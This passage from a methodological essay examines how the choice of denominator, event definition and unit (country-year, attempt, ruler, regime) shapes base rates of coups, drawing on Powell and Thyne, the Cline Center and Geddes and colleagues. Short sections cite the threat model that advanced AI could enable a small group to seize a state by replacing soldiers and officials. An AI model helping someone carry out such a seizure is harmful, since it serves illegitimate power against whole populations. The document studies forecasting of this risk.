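# Unit of Analysis and Denominator Choice in Base Rates of Power Seizure

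## What a base rate of power seizure is and why its denominator matters

A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of opportunity in a chosen set of past cases. In a power seizure, somebody takes control of a state, or keeps hold of it, in breach of the rules for gaining and leaving office. Political scientists have counted one kind more thoroughly than any other: the coup, an illegal attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. (A leader already in office who illegally extends their own power carries out a self-coup, which some counts of coups include and others leave out.)

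A base rate is the number of events divided by the total amount of opportunity for them. That total is the denominator, which statisticians also call the exposure. Scholars argue about which events belong in the numerator, but they can at least observe a coup. Because nobody can observe an opportunity for one, a forecaster has to decide what to count as an opportunity: a year in the life of a country, a ruler, or an attempt. This choice sets the unit of analysis, and the same history yields very different base rates under different units.

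### One table, three rates

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) classifies 10,764 country-years, each one country observed for one year, using a coup dataset from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. There were coup attempts in 839 of them, with 463 classified as failed and 376 as successful. The other 9,925 had no attempt.

| Event | Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
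|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | All country-years | 839 / 10,764 | 7.8% |
| Successful coup | All country-years | 376 / 10,764 | 3.5% |
| Successful coup | Country-years with an attempt | 376 / 839 | 45% |

The 3.5% and the 45% have the same 376 successes on top. The gap between them, nearly thirteenfold, comes entirely from the denominator. (Strictly, the 45% is not quite a rate per attempt, because Baker and colleagues merge several coups in one country-year into one.)

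Both are correct base rates of a successful coup. An attempt occurs in 7.8% of country-years, and 45% of those have a success, which gives 3.5%. For a country like those in the table, a forecaster can start from either rate and reach the same estimate. The choice matters in a place or period where attempts have become more or less frequent. Suppose a new technology doubles the number of attempts without changing their chance of success. A forecaster who still uses 3.5% per country-year will be too low by about half. One who uses 45% has the right figure for each attempt, but still has to do the hard part, which is estimating how many attempts to expect.

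The choice of denominator is a bet on which ratio will stay stable. The data lean slightly towards using attempts as the denominator. Baker and colleagues report that coup attempts have become less frequent over the decades, while the share that succeed has stayed comparatively stable. That stability is open to question, because some of their models show regimes becoming harder to topple over time after controlling for income, growth and other country traits.

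Unlike the 3.5%, the 45% also has the weakness of depending on which failures are counted. The dataset labels 198 of the 463 failures "conspiratorial", but none of the 376 successes. This seems to reflect the labelling more than how often conspirators succeed, since a plot probably gets the label if the police break it up in time but not if it installs a new president. Excluding those 198 cases raises the success rate to 376 / 641, or 59%. The rate of success per country-year stays the same, because those 198 country-years remain in the denominator as years without a successful coup.

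### From a rate to a probability

Forecasters usually want the probability of at least one event over some period, such as the next ten years. The link between a rate and that probability is the hazard: the rate at which an event occurs per unit of exposure, among cases where it has not yet occurred. If the hazard stays constant, then

P = 1 − exp(−hazard × exposure)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In words: multiply the hazard by the exposure to get the number of events to expect on average; turn that into the chance of no event at all; subtract the result from one.

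To derive the exponential, we can divide an exposure E into n equal slices. With a hazard h, each slice has a chance of about hE/n of containing the event. The chance that no slice contains it is then about (1 − hE/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−hE) as n grows.

The 3.5% figure is the share of country-years with at least one successful coup, so it is already a P, for an exposure of one year. Inverting the formula gives a hazard of −ln(1 − 0.0349) = 0.0356 per country-year. Over ten years, the probability of at least one successful coup in a typical country is 1 − exp(−0.356), or 30%. Over thirty years it is 66%. Adding 3.5% thirty times would give 105%, which is impossible for a probability. For short periods and small hazards the two methods nearly agree, and people often skip the exponential.

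An expected number of events is easy to mistake for a probability. Good Authority (2017), a political science site, published forecasts of the risk of a coup attempt in each of 161 countries that year, and explained that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one attempt on average. If the countries are independent, the chance of at least one attempt among the ten is only 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), because in some years two or three of them have one and in others none does.

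The exposure also has to match the question. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, used an average of 1.65 successful coups a year worldwide between 1960 and 2023 to estimate about an 81% chance of at least one. That average came from a different dataset with a narrower definition of a coup. The formula gives 81% for a full year, but the same hazard gives 56% for half a year.

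Years and half-years differ only in unit size, meaning how finely one divides a single kind of exposure. A hazard of 0.0356 per country-year is 0.0030 per country-month, and twelve of those months give the same annual probability. The unit of analysis can also change without much harm. *Predicting Regime Change* describes CoupCast, a University of Central Florida system that estimates the chance that a coup will overthrow each national leader in each month. Leader-months and country-years both accumulate with calendar time, and a country normally has one leader at a time, so converting between them is mostly arithmetic.

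Country-years can't be converted into attempts by arithmetic, because the two units measure different kinds of exposure. When we count country-years, we assume that the opportunity to seize power grows with time, whereas when we count attempts, we assume it grows with the number of attempts. For example, ten years without an attempt in one country add ten country-years to the first denominator but add nothing to the second.

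### What a denominator takes for granted

Air travel has the same difficulty, though the data are better. A note from IATA (2018), the airlines' trade association, reproduces the economist Ian Savage's US figures for 2000–2009, which are 7.3 passenger deaths per billion passenger miles by car and 0.07 by plane. Flying is therefore about a hundred times safer than driving per mile. The gap is much smaller per trip, because flights are long. A passenger on a 750-mile flight, roughly the average for a US domestic jet, has about a one in 19 million risk of dying, which is about the same as on a seven-mile drive across town.

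The statistician Barnett (2007) argues in *Measure for Measure* that the choice of denominator is more than a matter of taste. Every denominator rests on an assumption about what the risk grows with, and one can test that assumption. Dividing by miles makes sense if each extra mile adds danger. Yet of the 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jets from 1987 to 2006, only one began at cruising altitude; the others came during takeoff, climb, descent or landing. The flights in these accidents were not especially long either, averaging 626 miles. Barnett concludes that a passenger's risk hardly depends on the length of the flight. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, but a rate per mile would make the two trips look equally risky because the distance is practically the same.

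Country-years may be a misleading denominator for coup rates. If most of the danger falls in a few weeks around a disputed succession, for example, a long calm reign adds many years to the denominator but very little risk, so the average rate per year is a poor guide to the dangerous weeks. Whether coups cluster this way should be checked against the historical record.

Another problem with deaths per million citizens, one of the nine safety measures that Barnett compares, is that it counts people who never fly. A denominator of country-years likewise includes years in which nobody was in a position to attempt a seizure of power. It works for measuring how often governments fall, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know how dangerous it is when a general has both a motive and the military force to act on it.

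The choice matters because the measures don't all rise and fall together. In Barnett's data, the other eight measures' correlations with the risk of death per flight across twenty years range from −0.18 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Barnett also rejects averaging the measures, because measures that start from contradictory premises have no sensible average. For example, averaging 3.5% per country-year and 45% per attempt gives about 24%, a figure with no meaningful denominator.

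### Choosing the cases is a different problem

After choosing the unit, a forecaster still has to decide which past cases to count. The cases judged similar to the one being forecast are called the reference class. France next year is a country-year, but it is also a year in a rich democracy, in a nuclear power, and in a country whose generals attempted a coup in 1961. Coups occur at a different frequency in each of these classes, and nothing about the case itself determines which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

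Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the main rival accounts of probability as well as those that define it as a frequency within a class. The rivals include accounts that treat a probability as a degree of belief. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, a coup has one probability given that the country is a rich democracy and another given that it has a history of mutiny, with no single true probability behind them. This removes a metaphysical puzzle, but the forecaster must still decide which conditional probability to act on.

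Choosing which cases to include is a separate decision from choosing which unit to count. A forecaster who studies rich democracies since 1950, for example, can count country-years, leaders or attempts to seize power. But counting attempts also narrows the cases, because it drops every country where nobody tried, even if the forecaster did not intend that.

The choice of cases also matters for the hazard formula, because an accurate average hazard can still mislead when the group is mixed. Baker and colleagues find that coup attempts are less likely in richer, more democratic and longer-lived regimes, so the 3.5% averages over countries with very unequal risks. In an extreme case, half of all countries would have twice the average hazard and the other half would have none. The rate in any one year would be almost the same, but the chance that a randomly chosen country has at least one successful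 coup over thirty years would be 44%, compared with 66% under the single average hazard. The chance is lower because the coups are concentrated in the risky half, where countries have them repeatedly. A forecaster who knows which half a country belongs to should use the hazard for that half.

### Why forecasters of AI-enabled seizures use these rates

There are no past cases of an AI-enabled seizure of power, so people who estimate its probability start from the frequency of coups and adjust. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people take over a state, even an established democracy, because AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Davidson cited the historical frequency of military coups as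 a reason not to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

If that argument is right, it also makes the old rates harder to apply to the transformative-AI period, the years in which AI goes from assisting people to outperforming them in most work that matters for power. Needing fewer accomplices could mean more attempts, a higher chance of success per attempt, or both, and these changes affect the rate differently under each denominator. The period is short, too. If it lasts two years, a typical country's chance of a successful coup in that time is 7% at the country-year hazard. If somebody is sure to make one attempt, and the historical success rate per attempt holds, the chance is 45%.

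Neither number is a forecast, but two careful people could start from different ones, adjust sensibly and still end up far apart. Forecasters also tend to state their results for a period of calendar time, as Davidson did for the next 5 and 30 years on a Future of Life Institute podcast, so anyone who counts in attempts or technological changes has to estimate how many will occur in that period. The remaining questions are which denominator fits a short period of transformative AI and how much of the disagreement between two published estimates comes from the unit alone.

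## Defining the event and counting it by country and year

Two base rates are comparable only if they count the same event, so a forecaster has to define the event before choosing a unit. The definition can change the count even when nobody disputes the facts. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez, and loyal troops brought him back about two days later. Wikipedia's *List of coups and coup attempts* reproduces entries from the Cline Center's coup registry, which counts both the removal and the counter-coup that reversed it as successful coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne call a coup successful only if the plotters hold power for seven days, so by their definition the removal was a failed attempt.

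### Two definitions of a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state try to unseat the chief executive illegally and openly. A revolt by Nepalese police over their food rations was a mutiny, because the police did not challenge the prime minister. Tanzania's army drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, but that was not a coup because the army was not part of the Ugandan state. A Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008 does not count because it was legal. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots and rumours, which are not open attempts, partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments invent plots to justify repression.

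These rules discard most of what other scholars have called coups. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists and removed duplicates, which left 1,259 alleged events. They kept 450 of these and added seven from their own search of the news, for a total of 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The discarded events include insurgent attacks, protests, assassinations and 171 events for which they found no evidence. Some of the 171 may well have happened in places that Western newspapers covered badly. Powell and Thyne found no statistically significant concentration of the unverifiable cases in particular regions or years.

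They concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It sensibly counts the 1991 Soviet coup as a failure, since the hardliners deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. A rival rule counts a coup as successful only if the plotters install a government of their own choosing, but applying it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. For example, the officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from standing, so whether they succeeded under this rule depends on whether they wanted an elected civilian government. For someone forecasting a lasting seizure of power, a week is a very low bar. The rate of takeovers that last five years must be lower than the rate of successful coups, but the totals alone do not show by how much.

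The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* is the largest registry of coups, and it uses a broader definition. The Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a coup as any organised, irregular effort to remove a national executive or to displace the top of another branch of government. The perpetrators can be rebels or dissidents from outside the state, and the target can be a legislature. A coup succeeds if it removes its target. According to the codebook that SamuelRiv quotes, the plotters need not take over the state, so some of the registry's successful coups are not seizures of power in the ordinary sense. The Center has a separate category for conspiracies, which are plots that the authorities stop before anyone acts.

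| Source | Period | Successful coups | Failed attempts | Conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | left out |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 |

That is 3.7 successful coups a year worldwide by the narrower definition and about 5.8 by the broader one. The difference in periods cannot explain the gap, because the Cline Center's period includes the quieter years after 2010. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains datasets on armed conflict, counted 225 successful coups between the end of the Second World War and late 2017, according to Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide*. That count leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, such as Seychelles, where Powell and Thyne record a coup in 1977.

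### Foiled plots and the success rate

The Cline Center's totals support two success rates. Dividing the 472 successes by the 880 coups launched gives 54%. Adding the 281 conspiracies to the denominator gives 472 / 1,161, or 41%. The second figure covers only plots that came to light, so it isn't quite a success rate per plot. Plots abandoned after a meeting or two probably never entered the registry.

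A forecaster needs to know which of these rates a published figure resembles, and the label is not always reliable. Baker and colleagues found a success in 45% of the country-years with a coup attempt, but they evidently counted conspiracies as failures. They have 463 country-years with a failed coup, while the registry lists only 408 failed attempts over a longer period. Merging several attempts in one country-year can only reduce the number, so the extra failures must be something other than failed attempts. The gap is wider for the February 2023 edition they cite, since the Cline Center listed 346 failed attempts in an edition from two months earlier and 352 in its *Coup d'État Project* for the period to 2023.

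They are almost certainly the 198 "conspiratorial" failures mentioned earlier, which Baker and colleagues interpret as attacks with little support. By the Cline Center's definition, a conspiracy never gets as far as an attack, so it could not have succeeded. The mistake is easy to make because the documentation in *Cline Center Coup d’État Project Dataset* describes a variable called "unrealized" that covers both unsuccessful coups and foiled plots. Without the 198, the share of country-years with an attempt falls from 7.8% to 6.0% (641 / 10,764). The resulting success rate of 59% is still above the registry's 54%, probably because a country-year with both a failure and a success is counted as a success.

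Success rates also fall as researchers look harder for failures. The registry grew from 1,000 events in the edition covering events through 2023 to 1,161 in early 2026, mostly through the addition of older events. According to the Cline Center's version history, 66 of the 161 additions came from re-examining events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Another 47 came from Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built in *The Varieties of Coups D’état* to record who carries out coups and why. Between the two editions, published two years apart, the number of successful coups rose by 7%, failed attempts by 16% and conspiracies by 37%. We would expect this pattern if historians rarely overlook the removal of a president but often overlook the arrest of some officers.

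### Seizures of power that are not coups

Coups are only some of the ways in which leaders lose or gain office illegally. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, count every case in which a leader enters or leaves office outside the state's own rules and conventions, whatever the method. They found 45 such changes in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. Using Powell and Thyne's data, they found only 16 coups up to the end of 2013, and 15 of those were also irregular leadership changes. (The exception was Togo in 2005, where the army installed a dead president's son.)

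The data cover about 26,000 country-months, or roughly 2,170 country-years. They include 45 changes, a rate of 2.1 per 100 country-years. The 16 coups, counted over a slightly shorter period, give a rate of about 0.75 per 100. Changes, the broader event, are nearly three times as frequent as coups, measured in the same countries and unit.

The higher figure, which counts all irregular changes, is not necessarily the better base rate for seizures of power. Military coups made up 35% of these changes and mass protests 38%. Romania's prime minister Emil Boc resigned in 2012 under pressure from protests against austerity, which counts as an irregular change even though nobody seized power. In Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo lost an election, refused to leave and fell to rebel forces in 2011, so the irregular change ended an illegal hold on power.

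Counts of irregular leadership changes miss self-coups because the leader stays in office. In Syria, for example, the assembly voted Khaled el-Azm in as premier in 1962, and he then dissolved it and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, removing 52 from their candidate list. Putting them back would raise the number of attempts by 11%, but the true increase is probably larger because most of the people who compiled the earlier lists were looking for challenges to a leader. A forecaster who worries about a president using AI to stay in office needs a count that includes self-coups, such as the Cline Center's registry or data built for the purpose.

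The United States shows how much the definition can change a single country's rate. The Cline Center classifies the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. According to Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, it was the second American entry in the center's registry, after a foiled conspiracy in 1948. The rate is therefore one attempt in the 77 years from 1945 to 2021, or 1.3% a year. It is zero under Powell and Thyne's rules, because the target was Congress and not the sitting executive.

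All these datasets count seizures of power within countries, and none of their definitions yields a case of somebody taking over the whole world. The numerator for a world takeover is therefore zero whichever unit of analysis is used, and any estimate has to come from national cases or from methods designed for events that have never happened.

### Building the country-year rate

Once the event is defined, a forecaster lists the countries and the years in which each was independent, marks the country-years that contain the event, and divides the number marked by the total. The best argument for this unit is that it requires little judgement. It is easier to agree that Peru existed in 1975 than to agree on how many Peruvians were in a position to seize power that year. Forecasts also usually concern a period of calendar time, so a forecaster can apply a rate per country-year without estimating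 how many attempts to expect. The faults come from what goes into the panel (the full set of country-years) and from treating every country-year in it alike.

The list of countries can also bias the rate. Baker and colleagues describe their data as covering about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. However, their 10,764 country-years equal exactly 138 countries times 78 years, and their edition of the registry covers the 78 years from 1945 to 2022. So the panel seems to contain 138 countries in every one of those years. If so, a country that became independent in 1960 contributes fifteen years in which it had no government of its own to overthrow, which lowers the rate. The selection of countries may raise it. The codebook for an earlier edition has events in 136 countries, which is close enough to 138 to suggest that the panel includes only countries that appear in the registry. If it does,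 it leaves out most of the calmest states in the world.

Two hypothetical corrections give a rough bound on these errors. If 30 countries with no successful coups are missing for all 78 years, adding their 2,340 country-years would lower the rate of successful coups from 3.5% to 2.9%. If 50 of the countries each have 15 years of colonial rule in the panel, removing those years would raise the rate from 3.5% to 3.8%. Both corrections are small compared with the threefold gap between coups and irregular leadership changes.

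Missing data can also shrink the panel. When Baker and colleagues add income, growth and other country traits to their models, gaps in those statistics leave only 5,076 country-years, less than half of the total. Countries in turmoil often publish no statistics, so the smaller panel may underrepresent them and produce a rate of power seizure that is too low.

#### Several coups in one year

Because Baker and colleagues merge the coups in a country-year, Venezuela's two entries for April 2002 become one. Across the whole panel the loss is noticeable. The registry had about 440 successful coups at the time, which the panel reduces to 376 country-years. Counting coups gives 4.1 per 100 country-years, whereas counting country-years with a coup gives 3.5. (This assumes that nearly all the coups fall within the panel.)

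If the hazard of a coup were constant, a few country-years would contain two by chance, and the 376 affected country-years would hold about 383 coups, but they held some 57 more than that. A successful coup seems to make another more likely soon afterwards, or the same crisis causes both. The merged count suits a forecaster estimating the chance that a government falls at least once this year, but it understates the expected number of coups. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* (2018) avoids the problem by recording the number of successful, failed and plotted coups in each year.

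#### Small countries and large ones

Each country counts once, so Seychelles has the same weight as China. This suits the question of how often governments fall, but not how many people live through a coup or how often somebody captures a state powerful enough to threaten others. Suppose that a third of countries have a 9% risk each year and the rest have none. The average per country is 3%. If that third contains only a tenth of the world's people, the average person's risk is 0.9%. Weighting by population or military strength would suit those last two questions better, but the estimate would then depend on a few large states with very few coups between them.

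#### Repeated events

Coup attempts recur in the same countries. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne* describes a version of their data that runs to 2015 and contains 474 attempts in 96 countries. Bolivia had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 14, which together make up 12% of the attempts.

Repeated observations of the same country make the average look more certain than it is, though they do not bias it. Treating all 10,764 country-years as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1% to 3.8% for the rate of successful coups. But Bolivia in 1979 and Bolivia in 1980 are hardly independent observations. If the panel holds only as much information as a tenth as many independent observations would, the interval widens to between 2.4% and 4.6%.

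#### Change over time

Coups peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successes each in 1963 and 1966, and Powell and Thyne found two smaller waves in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Good Authority reported that the world used to have five to ten attempts a year but averaged two to four between 2001 and 2017. The rate per country fell more steeply than the count because there were fewer independent states in the 1960s. Baker and colleagues' simplest trend implies that a country's chance of an attempt, including foiled plots, fell from about 10% in 1950 to 5.6% in 2021. The downward trend remains when they control for income, growth, democracy and the age of the regime, so greater wealth and democracy explain only part of it.

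More recent events make it risky to assume the decline will continue. ADF Magazine counts 11 African countries with military takeovers since 2020. Soldiers deposed the governments of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, and an attempt in Benin failed. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes an attempt on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought for several hours in Niger's capital against forces loyal to the junta that had seized power in 2023. Powell and Thyne provisionally added this attempt to their online data and said they would add its outcome within a week. They also plan to revise the whole dataset substantially, so rates based on it will need to be recalculated.

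The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of event. Under the broad definition, a successful coup occurred in 3.5% of country-years since 1945, compared with 0.75 per 100 country-years under the narrow definition between 2001 and 2013. Both the definition and the period contribute to this nearly fivefold gap, and separating their effects would require recounting one dataset over the other's years. The longer period provides more events but resembles the present less closely. A reasonable compromise is to fit a trend to the long period and give the last two decades more weight, while allowing for another wave of coups like the one in the Sahel.

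### Countries at risk and countries that hardly are

An average over all countries describes few of them well. Bolivia had 23 attempts from 1950 to 2015, or 35 per 100 country-years. Europe as a whole had 12 attempts between 1950 and 2010, four of them successful. With 30 to 35 European states in a typical year, that is about 0.6 attempts per 100 country-years. Even this rate is too high for the old, rich democracies, because Europe's total includes dictatorships and the collapsing Soviet Union.

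Forecasts for a single year differ less between countries than historical rates do. Good Authority's forecasts for 2017 gave Burundi a 12% chance of a coup attempt, Turkey 10%, Russia 6% and the United States about 2%. Burundi's risk is six times the American one, whereas Bolivia's historical rate is nearly sixty times Europe's. Some of this discrepancy arises because a country picked for having the most coups was unlucky as well as unstable, so its past rate overstates its future risk. But the forecasts probably also understate the real differences. The forecasters say that the American figure may seem high and attribute it to infant mortality, which their model uses as a sign of instability and which is higher in the United States than in other rich countries. The historical record is a weak test of the 2% figure, because a country with that annual risk would have about a one-in-four chance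 of going the 67 years from 1950 to 2016 without an attempt.

The usual remedy is to let the risk vary with income, democracy and similar traits. Beger and colleagues go further with a split-population model, which assumes that some countries are at risk of an irregular leadership change and others are practically immune. They say no sensible person would expect a military coup in Sweden, but few would be surprised by one in Egypt. The technique comes from medicine, where a month without a relapse doesn't show whether a patient is cured or will relapse later.

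The model has two parts. One equation estimates the probability that a country is at risk at all, mainly from traits that change slowly, such as income per person. The other estimates how soon the event will come if the country is at risk, mainly from things that change quickly, such as protests or clashes within the government. The estimated hazard for a particular country is the product:

hazard = (probability of being at risk) × (hazard if at risk)

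The first factor is high for Mali, which had a coup in 2012, and close to zero for Sweden, so bad news changes Sweden's estimate very little.

A long quiet spell lowers the first factor, because it is evidence of immunity. Let q be the share of countries at risk and h their constant hazard. A country at risk gets through t years without an event with probability exp(−ht), and an immune country always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a country with t quiet years behind it is at risk is

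q × exp(−ht) / (1 − q + q × exp(−ht))

Suppose that half of all countries are at risk, with a hazard of 7.1% a year, so that the average hazard is about 3.6%. After a country has gone 30 years without a coup, exp(−ht) is 0.12, and the probability that it is at risk has fallen from 50% to 11%. Its hazard is then 0.75% a year, about a fifth of the average. A country that had a coup last year must be in the at-risk half, so its hazard is 7.1%. Using the average for both countries would overstate the first country's hazard by a factor of nearly five and understate the second's by half.

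The approach has had some success. On 8 May 2014, Beger and colleagues delivered forecasts that placed Thailand among the five countries at highest risk for the following months, and the Thai army seized power on 22 May. One correct forecast is weak evidence, though, and 45 events are few for sorting 168 countries into two groups. In the version of the model that uses leaders' characteristics, none of the variables that separate countries at risk from immune ones is statistically significant. Beger and colleagues respond that significance is a poor guide to how well a model predicts, so they judge their models on later data they held back.

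Their coding of immunity is a more serious weakness for forecasting. They code a period as at risk if it ended in an irregular change, and as immune if the data ended first. A country whose first coup comes the year after the data end therefore enters the model as immune. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a country's immunity can change over time. Canada, for example, could be safe one year and at risk the next if some disaster changed its circumstances. Forethought's argument that advanced AI could enable a coup even in an established democracy implies that AI could move countries from the immune group to the at-risk group. If that is right, these countries' long histories without irregular changes reflect conditions that no longer hold.

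### From a country rate to a world rate

Expected numbers of events can simply be added across countries, even when the countries differ greatly. If country i has probability pᵢ of an attempt this year, the expected number worldwide is the sum of all the pᵢ. If the countries are independent and each probability is small, the chance of at least one attempt somewhere is close to

1 − exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

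Good Authority's 161 country forecasts for 2017 add up to about five attempts, three of them successful. From these totals, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one attempt and a 95% chance of at least one success. The forecasters thought their total was probably too high, because their models drew heavily on decades with more coups. At the rate since 2001 of two to four attempts a year, the chance of at least one attempt would be between 86% and 98%.

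The same method works for the historical counts. Beger and colleagues' 45 irregular changes over 157 months average 3.4 a year worldwide, which implies a 97% chance of at least one in any given year. The 16 coups average 1.2 a year, which implies a 71% chance. Both kinds of event are therefore common worldwide even though they are rare in any one country, so a forecaster who says that coups are rare and another who says that they happen in most years may be using the same data.

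The average country rate is enough to calculate the expected number of events worldwide. A hundred countries at 3% produce three expected events a year, and so do fifty at 6% with fifty at zero. Questions about particular countries require those countries' own rates. For instance, the forecasts for the United States and Russia give an 8% chance of an attempt in at least one of the two (1 − 0.98 × 0.94). Someone who expects only a few states to have the most capable AI should add up the risks of just those states. Neither the worldwide total nor the sum for a few states measures the chance that somebody takes over the world, since five countries could have coups in the same year without a world takeover.

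Independence is the weakest assumption here. Coups can spread between neighbouring countries, and a fall in commodity prices or a new technology can unsettle many governments at once. If the individual probabilities are right, these shared causes do not change the expected number of events, but they concentrate the events in fewer years. The chance of at least one event in a given year is then lower than the formula gives, and the chance of many is higher.

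## Counting by ruler, regime and ruling coalition

Country-years follow the calendar, while other units begin and end with political events. A ruler's tenure runs from the day a person takes power to the day they lose it. A regime is a period in which one set of formal and informal rules governs how leaders are chosen and kept, so it can outlast several rulers. An autocratic spell is an unbroken stretch without democracy, and it can contain several regimes.

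An upheaval that ends a ruler's tenure may or may not also end the regime or the spell of autocratic rule. When Islamist gunmen assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the same group went on ruling. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, treat this as a new ruler in an old regime. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 ended the regime but not the autocratic spell, because clerics replaced the monarchy with another autocracy. Tunisia's dictator Zine Ben Ali fled in January 2011 and the country moved towards democracy, which ended his tenure, the regime and the spell.

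### Iran since 1925

Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy in Iran in December 1925. Two shahs and three supreme leaders have ruled the country since then. The latest, Mojtaba Khamenei, became supreme leader about a week after American and Israeli airstrikes killed his father, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, according to Hafezi and McDowall (2026) in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*.

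The dataset behind Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* has a single autocratic spell for Iran. Geddes and colleagues count two regimes, the monarchy and the Islamic Republic. The Historical Regimes Data, introduced in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig 2018), divide the same history into five. In these data, a new regime begins in 1941, after British and Soviet troops invaded, and another in 1953, when a CIA-backed coup overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. The eleven weeks between the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic in April also count as a separate regime.

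| Unit | Cases | Endings | Endings per 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic spell (Svolik) | 1 | none | 0 |
| Regime (Geddes and colleagues) | 2 | 1979 | 1 |
| Regime (Djuve and colleagues) | 5 | 1941, 1953, January 1979, April 1979 | 4 |
| Ruler | 5 | 1941, 1979, 1989, 2026 | 4 |

All three datasets stop before 2026, so the table assumes that the Islamic Republic is still the same regime. A coder with a low threshold for regime change might disagree. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has led decision-making since Khamenei was killed, and that it is unclear how much power the new supreme leader has.

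The last two rows give the same rate, but only the upheavals of 1941 and January 1979 appear in both. The count of rulers includes Ruhollah Khomeini's death in 1989, although nobody seized power then. It leaves out the 1953 coup because the Shah kept the throne, and Geddes and colleagues' count leaves it out too. Djuve and colleagues include it because Mosaddeq was an elected prime minister with real power, and the Shah's personal rule followed. A forecaster estimating how often a ruler breaks free of constraints would want 1953 in the numerator, but most ways of counting Iran's history omit it.

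### How far rulers and regimes diverge

Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in all countries with more than a million people. Within that period, these regimes lasted a total of 4,587 country-years, an average of about 16 each. About 45% of leadership changes in these autocracies also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

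Researchers who study how long autocracies survive have often used other units as proxies for regimes. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, half the average for regimes, so a researcher who treats every change of leader as the end of a regime understates how long regimes last by about 50%. Other researchers count a regime as over only when the country crosses a threshold on Polity, an index that runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. The median spell by that measure lasts 28 years, compared with a median of 14 for regimes, so regimes appear to last about twice as long as they do. Since doubling the duration roughly halves the estimated rate of breakdown, that rate can vary about fourfold between the two proxies.

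The choice of unit can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. Adam Przeworski and several co-authors concluded from data on spells of dictatorship that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues reply that the data show only that crises do not make democratisation more likely. If a crisis helps one junta overthrow another, the spell continues and the overthrow is not counted in the numerator.

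The gap between the rate per ruler and the rate per regime depends on how the autocracy works, so no single factor converts one into the other. The two rates are similar in personalist dictatorships, where one person controls policy and appointments, because the regime usually falls with the ruler. They differ more in other autocracies. The yearly figures below come from Geddes and colleagues, whose rates for rulers exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions. The five-year figures assume that the yearly rate stays constant.

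| Type of autocracy | Ruler ousted, per year | Regime ends, per year | Ruler ousted within 5 years | Regime ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | about 5% | about 2% | 23% | 10% |
| Military, with officers ruling jointly | 16–20% | about 13% | 58–67% | 50% |

For power seizure, the regime is arguably the best of these units. A change of regime means that power has passed to a different group or that the rules for holding it have changed, whereas a change of ruler can happen simply because a ruler dies of natural causes. But researchers have to decide where one regime ends and the next begins. In the country-years that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, a total of 487, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. The two datasets define a regime in nearly the same way, but Djuve and colleagues accept smaller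 rule changes as the start of a new one, so their breakdown rate is almost twice as high.

Both thresholds are defensible. Military officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, and a dataset based only on whether the military ruled would have one regime. Geddes and colleagues count three, because an alliance of populist officers and civilians gave way to a junta of commanders in 1969 and then to Hugo Banzer's personal rule in 1971. Mussolini's rise is harder to classify. The king invited him to form a government under the existing constitution in October 1922, and a law of November 1923 guaranteed the largest party a majority. Djuve and colleagues code the months in between as a separate regime, so his seizure of power produces two regime changes. They argue that leaving out such transitional regimes would overstate how long regimes last. That is reasonable for a study of duration, but a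 forecaster counting seizures should merge such changes so that a single takeover in stages isn't counted as two.

### Why the share per ruler is so large

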